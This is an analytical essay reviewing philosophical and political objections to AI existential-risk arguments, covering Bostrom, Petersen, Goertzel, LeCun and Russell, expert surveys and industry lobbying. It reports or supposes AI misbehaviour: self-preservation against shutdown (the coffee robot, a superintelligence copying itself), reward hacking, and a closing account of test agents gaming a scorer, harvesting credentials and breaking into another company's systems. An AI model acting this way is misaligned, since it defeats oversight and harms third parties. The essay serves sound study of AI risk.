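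This is a good answer to the charge that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence." All of the machine's reasoning, even the reasoning that leads it to abandon paperclips, is skill at achieving a goal. A machine also may not need moral insight to escape human control, since strategy, persuasion and hacking might be enough.

But Häggström admits that his reply could fail if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: objective moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent machine could discover them, and discovering them would compel it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. If it does, a superintelligence might not have a stable goal of making paperclips, so he concedes "a bit of circularity" in assuming that it would.

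A machine that discovered the true morality might still endanger humanity. Häggström points to a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. The machine could then have a moral reason to replace human beings with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Müller and Cannon accept that objective morality might call for human extinction, but they think it would then be odd to call extinction a risk.

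Häggström is less convincing when he says that the risk argument still holds because the chance of catastrophe would be above zero. By that standard, almost no objection to any risk could succeed. But he adds that he doesn't mean a tiny chance, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at around 10 percent, for reasons he gives in a book.

Häggström's reply also depends on a machine that has a definite goal and knows what it is. He suggests that people who search for the meaning of life are confused about their own goals, while the paperclip machine is clear about its own. Someone who holds the design version could answer that a trained machine might be as confused as people are. Häggström does consider another possibility, suggested by Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine's goals change over time and settle at one of a limited number of end points.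 The designers would then need to start the machine near a good end point. This is a more useful way to think about machines whose goals nobody wrote down, though Häggström doesn't develop it far.

Müller and Cannon think a machine with only instrumental intelligence could still do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, but they don't think this damage would come from superintelligence.

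### Goals too detailed to write down

The philosopher Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that programmers could give a machine even the goal of making paperclips, because they would have to specify what counts as one. They would have to settle whether staples count, and whether a paperclip still counts if it is 20 nanometers long, would snap at once, or exists only in a simulation. Showing the machine a sample and telling it to make more things like that doesn't help, because the instruction doesn't specify which features of the sample matter.

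The most important question is whether an object is still a paperclip if nobody could ever use it to clip paper. If it isn't, the machine has a reason not to turn all the paper and people into paperclips.

Petersen builds an argument for optimism on this:

1. A goal that is even slightly abstract involves more detail than programmers can write in advance.
2. A superintelligence with such a goal must therefore learn what the goal is.
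3. It would do this by making its possible goals and its beliefs fit together as well as it could.
4. To plan coherently, it has to treat its future selves as partners in the same project. Software is easy to copy and change, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a descendant, or between its own project and that of the people who made it.
5. It would therefore take its makers' purposes into account, and then everyone else's, which is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

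In the third step, Petersen answers a puzzle about learning. If a machine revises its final goal because the goal fails to meet some standard, meeting that standard was already its real final goal. If it has no standard, the revision is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't change what a person wants. He responds by making coherence the standard. Coherence can rule out a goal that both requires and forbids very small paperclips, but he thinks it is too formal to be a goal itself.

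Petersen supports the fourth step with the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who dislikes pain but never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. She schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks a coherent planner couldn't work against itself in this way.

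Hortense shows why a planner should cooperate with its future self, but Petersen also needs the machine to adopt the purposes of people who came before it, which is the weakest part of his argument. A machine can know why its makers wanted paperclips without wanting paperclips for the same reason. People know that evolution gave them a sex drive because it led to reproduction, and many use contraception anyway. Coherence also doesn't guarantee kindness. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula, a tyrant who aims to cause as much suffering as possible.

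Petersen himself raises the further problem that programmers might be able to specify one kind of paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and size. A machine with that goal would have nothing to learn, and "we would still be in serious trouble." He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, and he admits that this is not much of a victory for his side.

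Petersen's first two steps are much stronger than his conclusion, and Bostrom largely accepts them. Petersen quotes Bostrom as saying that writing out human goals in code appears "hopelessly out of reach," so it is unfair to accuse Bostrom of thinking that programmers can simply type in what people value. Petersen adds that the paperclip goal, which is supposed to be simple, has the same problem.

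But this doesn't show that learned goals would be better than written ones. Petersen describes a machine that receives a reward whenever its camera shows a big pile of paperclips, and that may learn to stare at photographs of paperclips instead. He hopes that several reward signals would be harder to cheat than one, just as people evolved separate rewards for eating and mating. The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because people have found ways to enjoy both without producing the results for which those rewards evolved.

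### What is possible and what is likely

In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) accepts much more of the risk argument than his reputation as a skeptic suggests. Baum lists him among those who deny that superintelligence would be catastrophic. Yet Goertzel expects machines to surpass people enormously, improve themselves and become very hard to predict. He also agrees that a machine with friendly goals would probably lose them eventually if it could freely modify itself. But he rejects the claim that all this would probably end the human race.

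His case against Bostrom is roughly this:

1. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle.
2. People won't pick a machine at random from all possible minds. They will build it, teach it and work with it, and those experiences will shape its goals.
3. The stories in which a machine follows its instructions to absurd lengths mostly involve an explicit utility function. A machine that picked up human values by dealing with people wouldn't necessarily have one.
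4. So the risk argument shows that a catastrophe is possible, but not that it is likely.

Goertzel mocks arguments about what is possible in principle. He writes that physics allows a person's head to turn spontaneously into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about it. He has a similar complaint about instrumental convergence, which Bostrom says holds for a "wide range" of goals. Goertzel asks whether that means 10 percent, 1 percent or 0.01 percent, and says nobody knows enough to answer.

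*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about Armstrong's defense of orthogonality, one of the two references Yampolskiy relies on. Armstrong meant that very few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but a reader could easily take him to mean that all combinations are about equally likely, which would be far more alarming. The essay's other criticism is that Armstrong argues only against the extreme view that every superintelligence people design must end up with one of a few goals. A critic can reject that view and still think some goals are much more likely than others.

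This objection is sound against anyone who treats orthogonality as proof of danger. It is weaker against the whole risk argument, because a possibility can deserve attention without being probable. Goertzel's comparison with the chicken is unfair because physics gives us reason to think the chicken is extremely unlikely, whereas he says nobody knows how likely a dangerous machine is. If that is true, a low estimate from Goertzel is no better justified than a high one from Bostrom.

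Goertzel's hopes for a good upbringing also fit badly with his view that self-modifying machines will probably lose their original goals, since the values people taught a machine might not last. He replies that the descendants of a well-taught machine wouldn't be random either, which is true, but they could still be indifferent to people. He allows that a machine could learn the wrong lessons, or behave well until it was strong enough to turn on its makers. He suggests experimenting on weaker machines to learn when this happens, which would be better evidence than either side's intuitions.

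He has a more original argument against the idea that machines will protect themselves and keep their goals. Suppose one machine builds only successors that share its identity and goals, while its rival can build any successor. The rival has more options, so it will probably build the stronger successor and win. The winner may therefore not have preserved any particular goal.

This is a reasonable criticism of the claim that advanced machines would generally guard their goals. But it offers little comfort, because the winning machines would be the ones best at producing powerful successors, and nothing in the competition would reward concern for people. Goertzel doesn't think such competition is very likely.

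Goertzel's broader complaint is that Bostrom and Yudkowsky think of intelligence as the pursuit of rewards. He prefers the idea of "open-ended intelligence," from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute. In their account, intelligence grows out of interactions among many parts and needs no goal set in advance. Goertzel points out that human goals shift constantly and have only a limited influence on what people do.

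Yet his own software project, OpenCog, has explicit goals set by programmers, and he calls it "far more goal-driven than any human being." He adds that these goals guide the system without rigidly controlling it, and that the system may redefine them. OpenCog is therefore a counterexample to the design version's claim that nobody builds real AI with a goal written in code. It may also be a counterexample to the idea that such a goal stays the same.

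### Studies that don't assume the skeptics are wrong

Other scholars have tried to state skeptical arguments fairly before judging them. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) say that skeptics of this risk get plenty of space in the media but little careful treatment in academic journals. They choose three arguments, restate each as numbered premises and a conclusion, and test the premises. They deliberately don't attribute a whole argument to any one person, so they don't have to decide whether a particular critic was confused or insincere.

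| Argument | Main claim | Reply | Closest version of the programmed-goal objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI does now. | Interest in present harms has held steady or grown. | None |
| Human frailty | AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, so it is enough to work on those. | Finding out which failings matter may require studying takeover scenarios. | Harm |
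| Checkpoints | People will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, starting with the decision not to build it. | A superintelligence could get around the later checkpoints, and the first one requires people to recognize the danger and cooperate. | Engineer |

The programmed-goal objection isn't one of the three arguments, but parts of it appear in two of them. The argument from human frailty resembles the harm version because it traces the danger back to people. It is easier to defend because its human failings include carelessness, such as giving an AI the wrong instructions, as well as malice. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that if every mistake counts as a human failing, the argument becomes trivially true. Any disaster caused by a technology would then be a human failing, and knowing this wouldn't help anyone prevent another.

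The checkpoints argument includes Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer: "don't build one." This is close to the engineer version, but it advises people not to build the machine rather than predicting that they won't. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would follow the advice, noting that no leading AI company joined the six-month development pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. (Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the institute.) That is some evidence of how companies behave under competition, but it doesn't show what they would do if they agreed that a particular machine was dangerous.

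The meaning version appears only in the paper's introduction, in a quotation from the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. She told the newspaper *El País* that she didn't believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values." In the next sentence she said that existential threats take attention away from more important things. Swoboda and colleagues give the point about attention a whole section but don't return to the one about values.

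Swoboda and colleagues probably left out the programmed-goal objection because of how they chose their list. They picked the arguments they believed were most popular, without counting how often each one appeared, and they wanted arguments that scholars had mostly ignored. Müller and Cannon had already given philosophers a version of Mitchell's first point, and Swoboda and colleagues mention that paper as an exception to the general neglect. So the omission is not evidence that the objection is weak or that people have stopped making it.

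The omission leaves a gap in their reply to the checkpoints argument. They say that a superintelligence would expect people to try to switch it off and would prepare by copying itself to other computers. This assumes that the machine would want to keep running, contrary to the drives version. They say in their summary of the risk argument that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, but they never consider a critic who disputes this.

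In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) study why people disagree about a different question, whether artificial general intelligence will transform society at all. They call those who expect this "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics," and divide each camp into strong and weak forms according to how confident its members are about long-term predictions. They trace the history of the two camps and look for the beliefs behind each side's forecasts.

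They find three questions that technical knowledge can't settle:

- Can intelligence exist outside living things, and could people recognize it if it did?
- How far into the past and future should forecasters look?
- Will technological progress speed up, stay steady or stall?

Fisher and Severini find weaknesses on both sides. The inventor Ray Kurzweil treats accelerating progress almost as a law of the universe. His critic Theodore Modis thinks growth always levels off, and in 2005 he predicted that internet use would settle at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent. Fisher and Severini put the heavier burden of proof on the transformationalists, who have to answer all three questions in a particular way. This requirement is probably too demanding, because a company could build a transformative machine even if most other technologies were advancing slowly.

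Fisher and Severini don't discuss the programmed-goal objection because they set aside the question of whether advanced AI would help or harm people. Their two camps, transformationalists and skeptics, therefore don't match the sides in the dispute about goals. Goertzel, who in 2015 expected human-level AI within one or two decades, would be a transformationalist alongside Bostrom, even though they disagree about whether advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Fisher and Severini count Searle among the skeptics because he doubts that a machine could be intelligent, and they don't mention his argument about motives.

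Their approach could still help with the dispute about goals, since part of it isn't technical either. Petersen, as do Müller and Cannon, thinks a machine could improve its final goals by reasoning about them. Häggström thinks it would normally judge any new goal by the one it already had. Philosophers have argued about this since Hume, and an expert on neural networks has no special authority to settle it. But the same expert would know much more than most philosophers about whether training gives a machine a definite goal.

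## Whether the objection is a political device

Baum calls skepticism politicized when its purpose is something other than better understanding, and in 2018 he found only hints of such skepticism about superintelligence. Petersen, Goertzel and Häggström argue about AI goals in papers and long reviews, where what they mainly stand to gain is winning the argument. The same claims could also help a company avoid regulation.

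The best evidence that the objection is a political device would be a private document that contradicts a public statement, like the ExxonMobil files Baum cites. Without one, an investigator can look for money from people who benefit from the objection, coordination among those who make it, repetition after someone has refuted it, and a close fit between the objection and the speaker's interests.

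### Money and coordination

No company is known to have paid Searle, Pinker or Loosemore to say that machines have only the goals people give them. LeCun's case is harder because he was chief AI scientist at Facebook, now Meta, when he argued that drives such as self-preservation have to be programmed in, and the company has a large stake in how governments regulate AI. But Facebook hired him to build AI, so his salary wasn't payment for this argument.

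Yampolskiy reports one case in which some senior researchers privately contacted the people who had written a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, concerned that it might harm the field's development and funding. This is close to the motive Baum suspected among academics. However, these researchers were worried about publicity for deliberately malevolent AI, a danger that the harm version of the objection already concedes.

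The people who make the objection also don't seem to be coordinating. Searle drew on his work on consciousness, Pinker on evolutionary psychology and LeCun on engineering. Their arguments also conflict with the design version, but that is weak evidence of independence, because people who only want to create doubt can tolerate contradictions. Shared drafts or the same phrases appearing in several places at once would be stronger evidence of coordination.

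### Repetition after correction

Pinker comes closest to failing this test. In Brussels in 2017, Häggström explained how self-preservation could emerge without being programmed, and about 20 minutes later Pinker asked why anyone would program it in. But in his later letter to Coyne, Pinker relied on the engineer version and conceded that a machine built only to make paperclips might wreak havoc. Someone repeating a slogan for political effect has little reason to concede that.

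LeCun also changed his argument when challenged. In a public Facebook discussion in 2019, Russell raised his example of the coffee-fetching robot, and LeCun answered that designers could add a safeguard to the robot's objective. LeCun had moved from the drives version of the objection to the engineer version, which did respond to Russell's argument, though poorly.

Repeating an objection after hearing a correction is suspicious only if the correction settled the matter. Anyone who still says that nobody is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ignoring easily checked facts. The origin of a machine's drives is less settled. Only about half of the machine learning experts in Field's survey agreed that such drives would emerge spontaneously, so a skeptic who still disagrees after hearing Omohundro's argument isn't necessarily being dishonest.

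### Whom the objection would help

Each version of the objection could help an AI company in public debate, but each could also embarrass it.

| Version | How it could help a company | How it could hurt a company |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | It directs attention to criminals who misuse AI. | It makes whoever programmed a harmful system responsible for the harm. |
| Drives | It makes the product look like an ordinary tool. | If the product resists being switched off, people will assume the company made it do so. |
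| Engineer | It suggests that the company's engineers will take care of safety. | Legislators may ask which safeguards the engineers use and make them compulsory. |
| Meaning | It suggests that more capable products will be safer. | It leaves the company without an excuse when a capable product ignores what its users meant. |
| Design | It makes older warnings about AI seem obsolete. | It admits that the company didn't write its product's goals and may not know what they are. |

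The engineer version fits a company's interests best, because it is a reason to leave safety to the company. The design version would be an odd argument to make to a regulator. The harm version is riskier for a company, whose lawyers would not want to encourage the idea that designers are responsible for what their machines do. Johnson and Verdicchio, who hold something close to the harm version, use it to argue for that idea.

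The clearest link between the objection and a political cause is an essay the investor Marc Andreessen published in June 2023. He wrote that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that it has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. This combines the drives version with something like Searle's argument about consciousness. Andreessen was arguing against restrictions on AI, and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in AI companies.

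Andreessen's essay is political advocacy and closely matches his financial interests. It probably counts, at least in part, as politicized skepticism in Baum's sense. But he may believe everything in it, and no known private statement of his contradicts it.

### Company campaigns against regulation

The larger campaigns have mostly used other arguments. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Meta said it would discourage developers from releasing their models openly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

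In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on American elections. It warns that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and help China win the AI race. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill.

These arguments work equally well whether or not a superintelligence would develop drives of its own. A voter can worry about China, for example, without having an opinion on instrumental convergence. The objection might even hurt a candidate in an election, since explaining why machines won't want to kill people draws voters' attention to that possibility.

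Company interests also differ. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Altman's colleague Brockman had helped pay for the campaign against state laws, so knowing that someone works for OpenAI isn't enough to predict what they will say about regulation.

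### The comparison with climate denial

Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk." He adapted the definition from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. As evidence of a consensus, he cites open letters signed by thousands of practitioners and the formation of industry coalitions. These show that many people want AI to be safe, but a person can sign such a letter and still doubt that a machine would develop unwanted goals.

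Elsewhere in the survey, Yampolskiy refers more narrowly to the consensus of the "AI Safety community," a self-selected group. He also quotes the conclusions of a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines and was skeptical overall. He lists "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried" among the biased objections. If most AI researchers weren't worried in 2021, skeptics weren't contradicting a consensus among them.

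Baum wrote in 2018 that there was rather little consensus about superintelligence. He had good reason to expect that to continue, because forecasts about superintelligence start from ideas about what intelligence is, and experts disagree about those too. Climate forecasts, by contrast, start from relatively simple physics that scientists can demonstrate in a laboratory, such as the way greenhouse gases trap heat.

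#### What the recent surveys found

The research group AI Impacts asked researchers about catastrophic risk in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10 percent responded. On the general question, respondents put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 18.3 percent on average, with a median of 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent.

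These figures make it hard to dismiss the risk as the concern of a few eccentrics, but they don't show a consensus like the one on climate change. An AI researcher who gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is exactly at the median, while a climate scientist who saw only a 10 percent chance that humans were warming the planet would be far outside the mainstream. A skeptic who says that AI probably won't destroy humanity therefore agrees with most of the respondents, and only one who calls the chance negligible clearly disagrees with them.

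Even that skeptic is disputing expert opinion, not a measurement like a temperature record. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors warn that expert opinion may be inaccurate on a question like this. People at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the previous round framed the extinction question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher says that people underestimate the method's reliability because they misunderstand it. Checks on the 2023 round found that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that only alarmed people replied but doesn't rule it out.

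AI Impacts didn't ask respondents how the catastrophe would happen. Someone who thinks AI would harm people only if a terrorist programmed it to could still answer 10 percent. A separate question about possible developments over the next 30 years comes closest to the dispute about goals. Forty-six percent of respondents rated a powerful AI with badly set goals, the central fear of the risk argument, as a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83 percent for AI that makes false information easier to spread.

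Portfolio also mentions another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible because people can take a remote danger seriously and still worry more about something else.

Other recent studies leave the same gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of them a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. But "catastrophic" included any financial loss above $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction, and the gravest risks on their list included weapons, competition and the concentration of power.

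The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) is about when AGI will arrive. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave a median probability of 80 percent that AGI will exist before 2100 and a median date of 2047. Experts gave similar answers. This counts against skeptics who think AGI is impossible, but people can agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about whether it would try to prevent people from switching it off.

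A small survey of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews in October 2026 is slightly more relevant. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 percent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 percent thought it somewhat plausible. Yet most respondents saw the main dangers in how people would use AI and how its spread would affect society. That view resembles the harm version and was common among the researchers in this sample.

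The comparison with climate denial therefore fails for the programmed-goal objection. Calling it denial would require evidence that nearly all experts agree on where a machine's goals come from, and none of these surveys provides it. Yampolskiy himself lists the claim that drives "Have to be Programmed In" under technical objections, not biased ones.

### The charge that superintelligence talk is political

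Some critics argue instead that the warnings about superintelligence are a political device. In a December 2025 Noema essay, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power." He argues that AI executives who warn about extinction make themselves seem indispensable, which lets them ask for enormous investment and very little oversight. Meanwhile, he says, the public forgets about warehouse workers whose every movement is tracked by an algorithm.

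O'Sullivan has stronger evidence of money and coordination than anyone has produced against the skeptics. Philanthropists associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, have given significant funding to AI safety research. The movement also encourages its members to take jobs in government and at AI companies. O'Sullivan quotes Jason Matheny, who once ran an American intelligence research agency, on the "low-hanging fruit" that effective altruists can pick in government positions.

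The companies also have a clear commercial interest in promoting AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes claims about AGI's transformative effects as central to their pitch to investors. O'Sullivan adds that Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI, used its influence when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman in 2023. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that the talk of saving humanity was really about profit. The episode does show that financial interests prevailed over the board, but the employees and executives involved may have had several motives.

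O'Sullivan's claim that the story helps companies avoid regulation fits some of his own examples poorly. He complains that President Biden's executive order on AI placed its most forceful obligations on large, highly capable models, which are the models the companies were building. If executives were spreading fear to escape oversight, they attracted it in this case. O'Sullivan could answer that rules about hypothetical dangers are less burdensome for companies than rules about present ones. That is plausible, but it needs evidence about compliance costs.

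The timing also weakens O'Sullivan's account of where the risk argument came from. Omohundro described the drives in 2008 and Bostrom published his two theses in 2012, before OpenAI existed. Companies didn't invent the argument to attract investors, though they may well exploit it now. O'Sullivan recognizes part of this history and allows that early work on superintelligence clarified questions about control and long-term risk.

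O'Sullivan mostly asks who benefits from the argument. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, also tries to show that the argument is false. Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, treats AGI as an illusion that distorts policy. *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), a summary of an earlier version from Mueller's own institute, the Internet Governance Project, lists three fallacies. The first is the idea that a machine could have humanlike general intelligence, and the third concerns the power people attribute to superior calculation.

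The second fallacy is anthropomorphism, attributing "human-like goals, desires, and self-preservation motives" to machines. This charge is close to the drives version of the objection. It is a fair criticism of anyone who imagines that a computer fears death, but a weaker one of Omohundro, whose argument doesn't depend on fear.

Mueller shows how the objection can openly serve a political purpose. He wants specific rules for specific uses of AI. Malone, who reported on his article for Georgia Tech, gives the example of doctors regulating medical AI. That approach makes sense if machines have no goals of their own, because each danger then comes from a particular use. But if machines might acquire their own goals, a rule for hospitals might not cover a danger that could appear in every industry at once. Mueller's policy depends partly on his view of machines, but that doesn't mean he holds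 the view to justify the policy.

Baum noted in 2018 that belief in superintelligence could also be useful. He suggested that companies might voice concern about it to seem responsible, much as polluters advertise concern for the environment. He also found a writer who cited superintelligence as a reason not to worry about climate change.

### When motives matter

Neither accusation settles whether a machine would develop its own goals. If a leaked memo showed that Andreessen didn't believe his own essay, Loosemore's argument about fallible machines would be as good or bad as before. Likewise, Omohundro's argument would be no weaker if every AI executive had warned about extinction only to raise money.

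Motives matter more when people have to take a speaker's word for something. Anyone can check the steps of Müller and Cannon's argument, whoever paid for their research. But outsiders can't easily check a company's claim that its engineers have installed reliable safeguards, and the company profits if people believe it. The engineer version of the objection therefore deserves the most suspicion when it comes from an AI company, and less when it comes from Pinker, who doesn't sell AI.

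The same rule applies to warnings. The nonprofit Palisade Research recently published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. When the conversation turned to marketing, another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged people to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

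People usually give extra weight to a statement that could go against the speaker's interests. A warning from an AI employee may be such a statement, since regulation could reduce the value of the employee's shares. But a frightening product can also sound like a powerful one, and powerful products attract investors. Irving's remarks are harder to explain as marketing, because he also says that companies could stop on their own. The interviews are still weak evidence of what most employees think, because Palisade found people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to accept.

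The AI Impacts respondents' answers are some evidence that concern isn't only a sales technique, because many respondents build careers on AI and few had an investor to impress with a high number. The answers are much weaker evidence about the drives version, since an honest estimate of 10 percent doesn't show whether the researcher was imagining a machine that had acquired its own goal or one that was following orders.

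## What decides between the verdicts

Whether the programmed-goal objection is true depends partly on how AI systems behave. Much more evidence about their behavior has emerged since 2025, including a serious incident at OpenAI in July 2026. A short statement by Yann LeCun shows which evidence matters, because it combines several claims that the classification schemes treat differently.

### LeCun's statement

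In a Facebook post that Yampolskiy quotes, LeCun makes roughly these points:

1. Evolution gave humans the desire to control resources and influence others, because it helped them survive.
2. There is no reason to build such drives into AI systems.
3. Some people say the drives would appear anyway, as subgoals of whatever objective the AI has. A robot told to fetch coffee might destroy everything in its path and work out how to stop people from turning it off.
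4. To build that robot, people would have to be extremely talented engineers and also "extremely stupid and careless" ones who left out obvious safeguards.

Yampolskiy files LeCun's whole statement under the heading that drives "Have to be Programmed In," but LeCun doesn't quite say that. His second point is about what engineers have reason to do. In his third, he describes Omohundro's argument fairly and says that competent engineers would keep subgoals from doing harm, without denying that subgoals could appear. The statement therefore depends mainly on the engineer version of the objection.

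Three of the points are LeCun's own claims. Baum, Russell and Yampolskiy would probably sort them as follows:

| Claim | Baum | Russell | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution gave humans these drives. | No class, since it isn't about AI | Not an objection by itself | Not in dispute |
| There is no reason to build the drives into AI. | Doubt that superintelligence would be catastrophic; unsettled | Oversimplified solution: leave the drives out | Technical mistake |
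| Only careless engineers would omit safeguards. | Doubt that superintelligence would be catastrophic; unsettled | Oversimplified solution: add safeguards | Part of the same technical mistake, with no separate reply |

The verdicts differ because Baum classifies an objection by what the skeptic concludes and whether anyone has shown it to be false, Russell by how people react to the problem, and Yampolskiy by subject. Evidence about engineers could change all three verdicts on the last claim. If obvious safeguards reliably work, Russell can't call them an oversimplified solution and Yampolskiy can't call the claim a mistake. If competent developers often leave them out, Baum could move the claim from unsettled to false.

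LeCun's second claim may not fit his own research. His proposed design for autonomous machine intelligence includes built-in costs that the machine tries to keep low. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that several of these costs work directly against human control. If that is right, engineers may have reasons to build in something like a drive after all.

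### Russell's coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the 2019 Facebook discussion in which Russell challenged LeCun. Russell called his point "a simple mathematical observation," and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing. It has a button that disables the person who might switch it off before it delivers the coffee, which would otherwise happen with probability *p*. Its expected score is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − *p* if it doesn't, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

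LeCun's answer amounts to changing the score. If the designers subtract a penalty *c* for pressing the button, pressing earns 1 − *c*, and the robot does better by pressing only when *p* is greater than *c*. With a penalty of 1 or more, it never does better by pressing. So Russell is right that the danger doesn't require a programmed drive, but a programmed safeguard can prevent it, as LeCun says, at least when there is only one button.

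Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many exceptions to write each one into the objective, and that companies would be under pressure to sell AI before it was safe enough. LeCun replied that designers could add new terms as problems appeared. His example was Facebook, which he said had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that Facebook had therefore put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The example supports both of them, because it shows a capable company making the mistake and then correcting it.

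LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of errands that end, but a machine that manages a power grid never finishes its job.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who had written an article with LeCun, doubted that attacking people would be the robot's best plan, since they might retaliate. He compared it to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which is a valid but unlikely solution. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who blogs as turntrout, thinks Zador had raised the question they should all have been discussing, which is how probable it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a machine learns to seek it, whereas Russell's calculation shows only that it can happen.

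The disagreement was partly about how much risk is acceptable. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of getting a machine's values right, while Russell was not. LeCun thought an accidental catastrophe very unlikely. He wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such." His claim is the harm version of the objection, applied to the largest harms.

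### Goals that nobody wrote

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent was a copy of a model that could run programs and work by itself for long periods. It had to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

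METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI offers to the public.

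Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness. But many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. METR had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about, or reaching, the program that scored the test | 97 |
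| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR had no time to check these labels in detail. The labels are also based on the agents' chains of thought, the notes a model writes while it works, and these may not show everything that caused its behavior.

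None of the reasons on the list is a wish to hurt anyone. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." The incident is strong evidence against the harm version as a claim about AI in general. Its defenders can point out that OpenAI had told the agents to break into a test program and had turned off some of its usual protections, but that instruction didn't extend to breaking into another company. The incident is weaker evidence against Searle's claim that a computer won't set out to destroy humanity, because a break-in is far less extreme.

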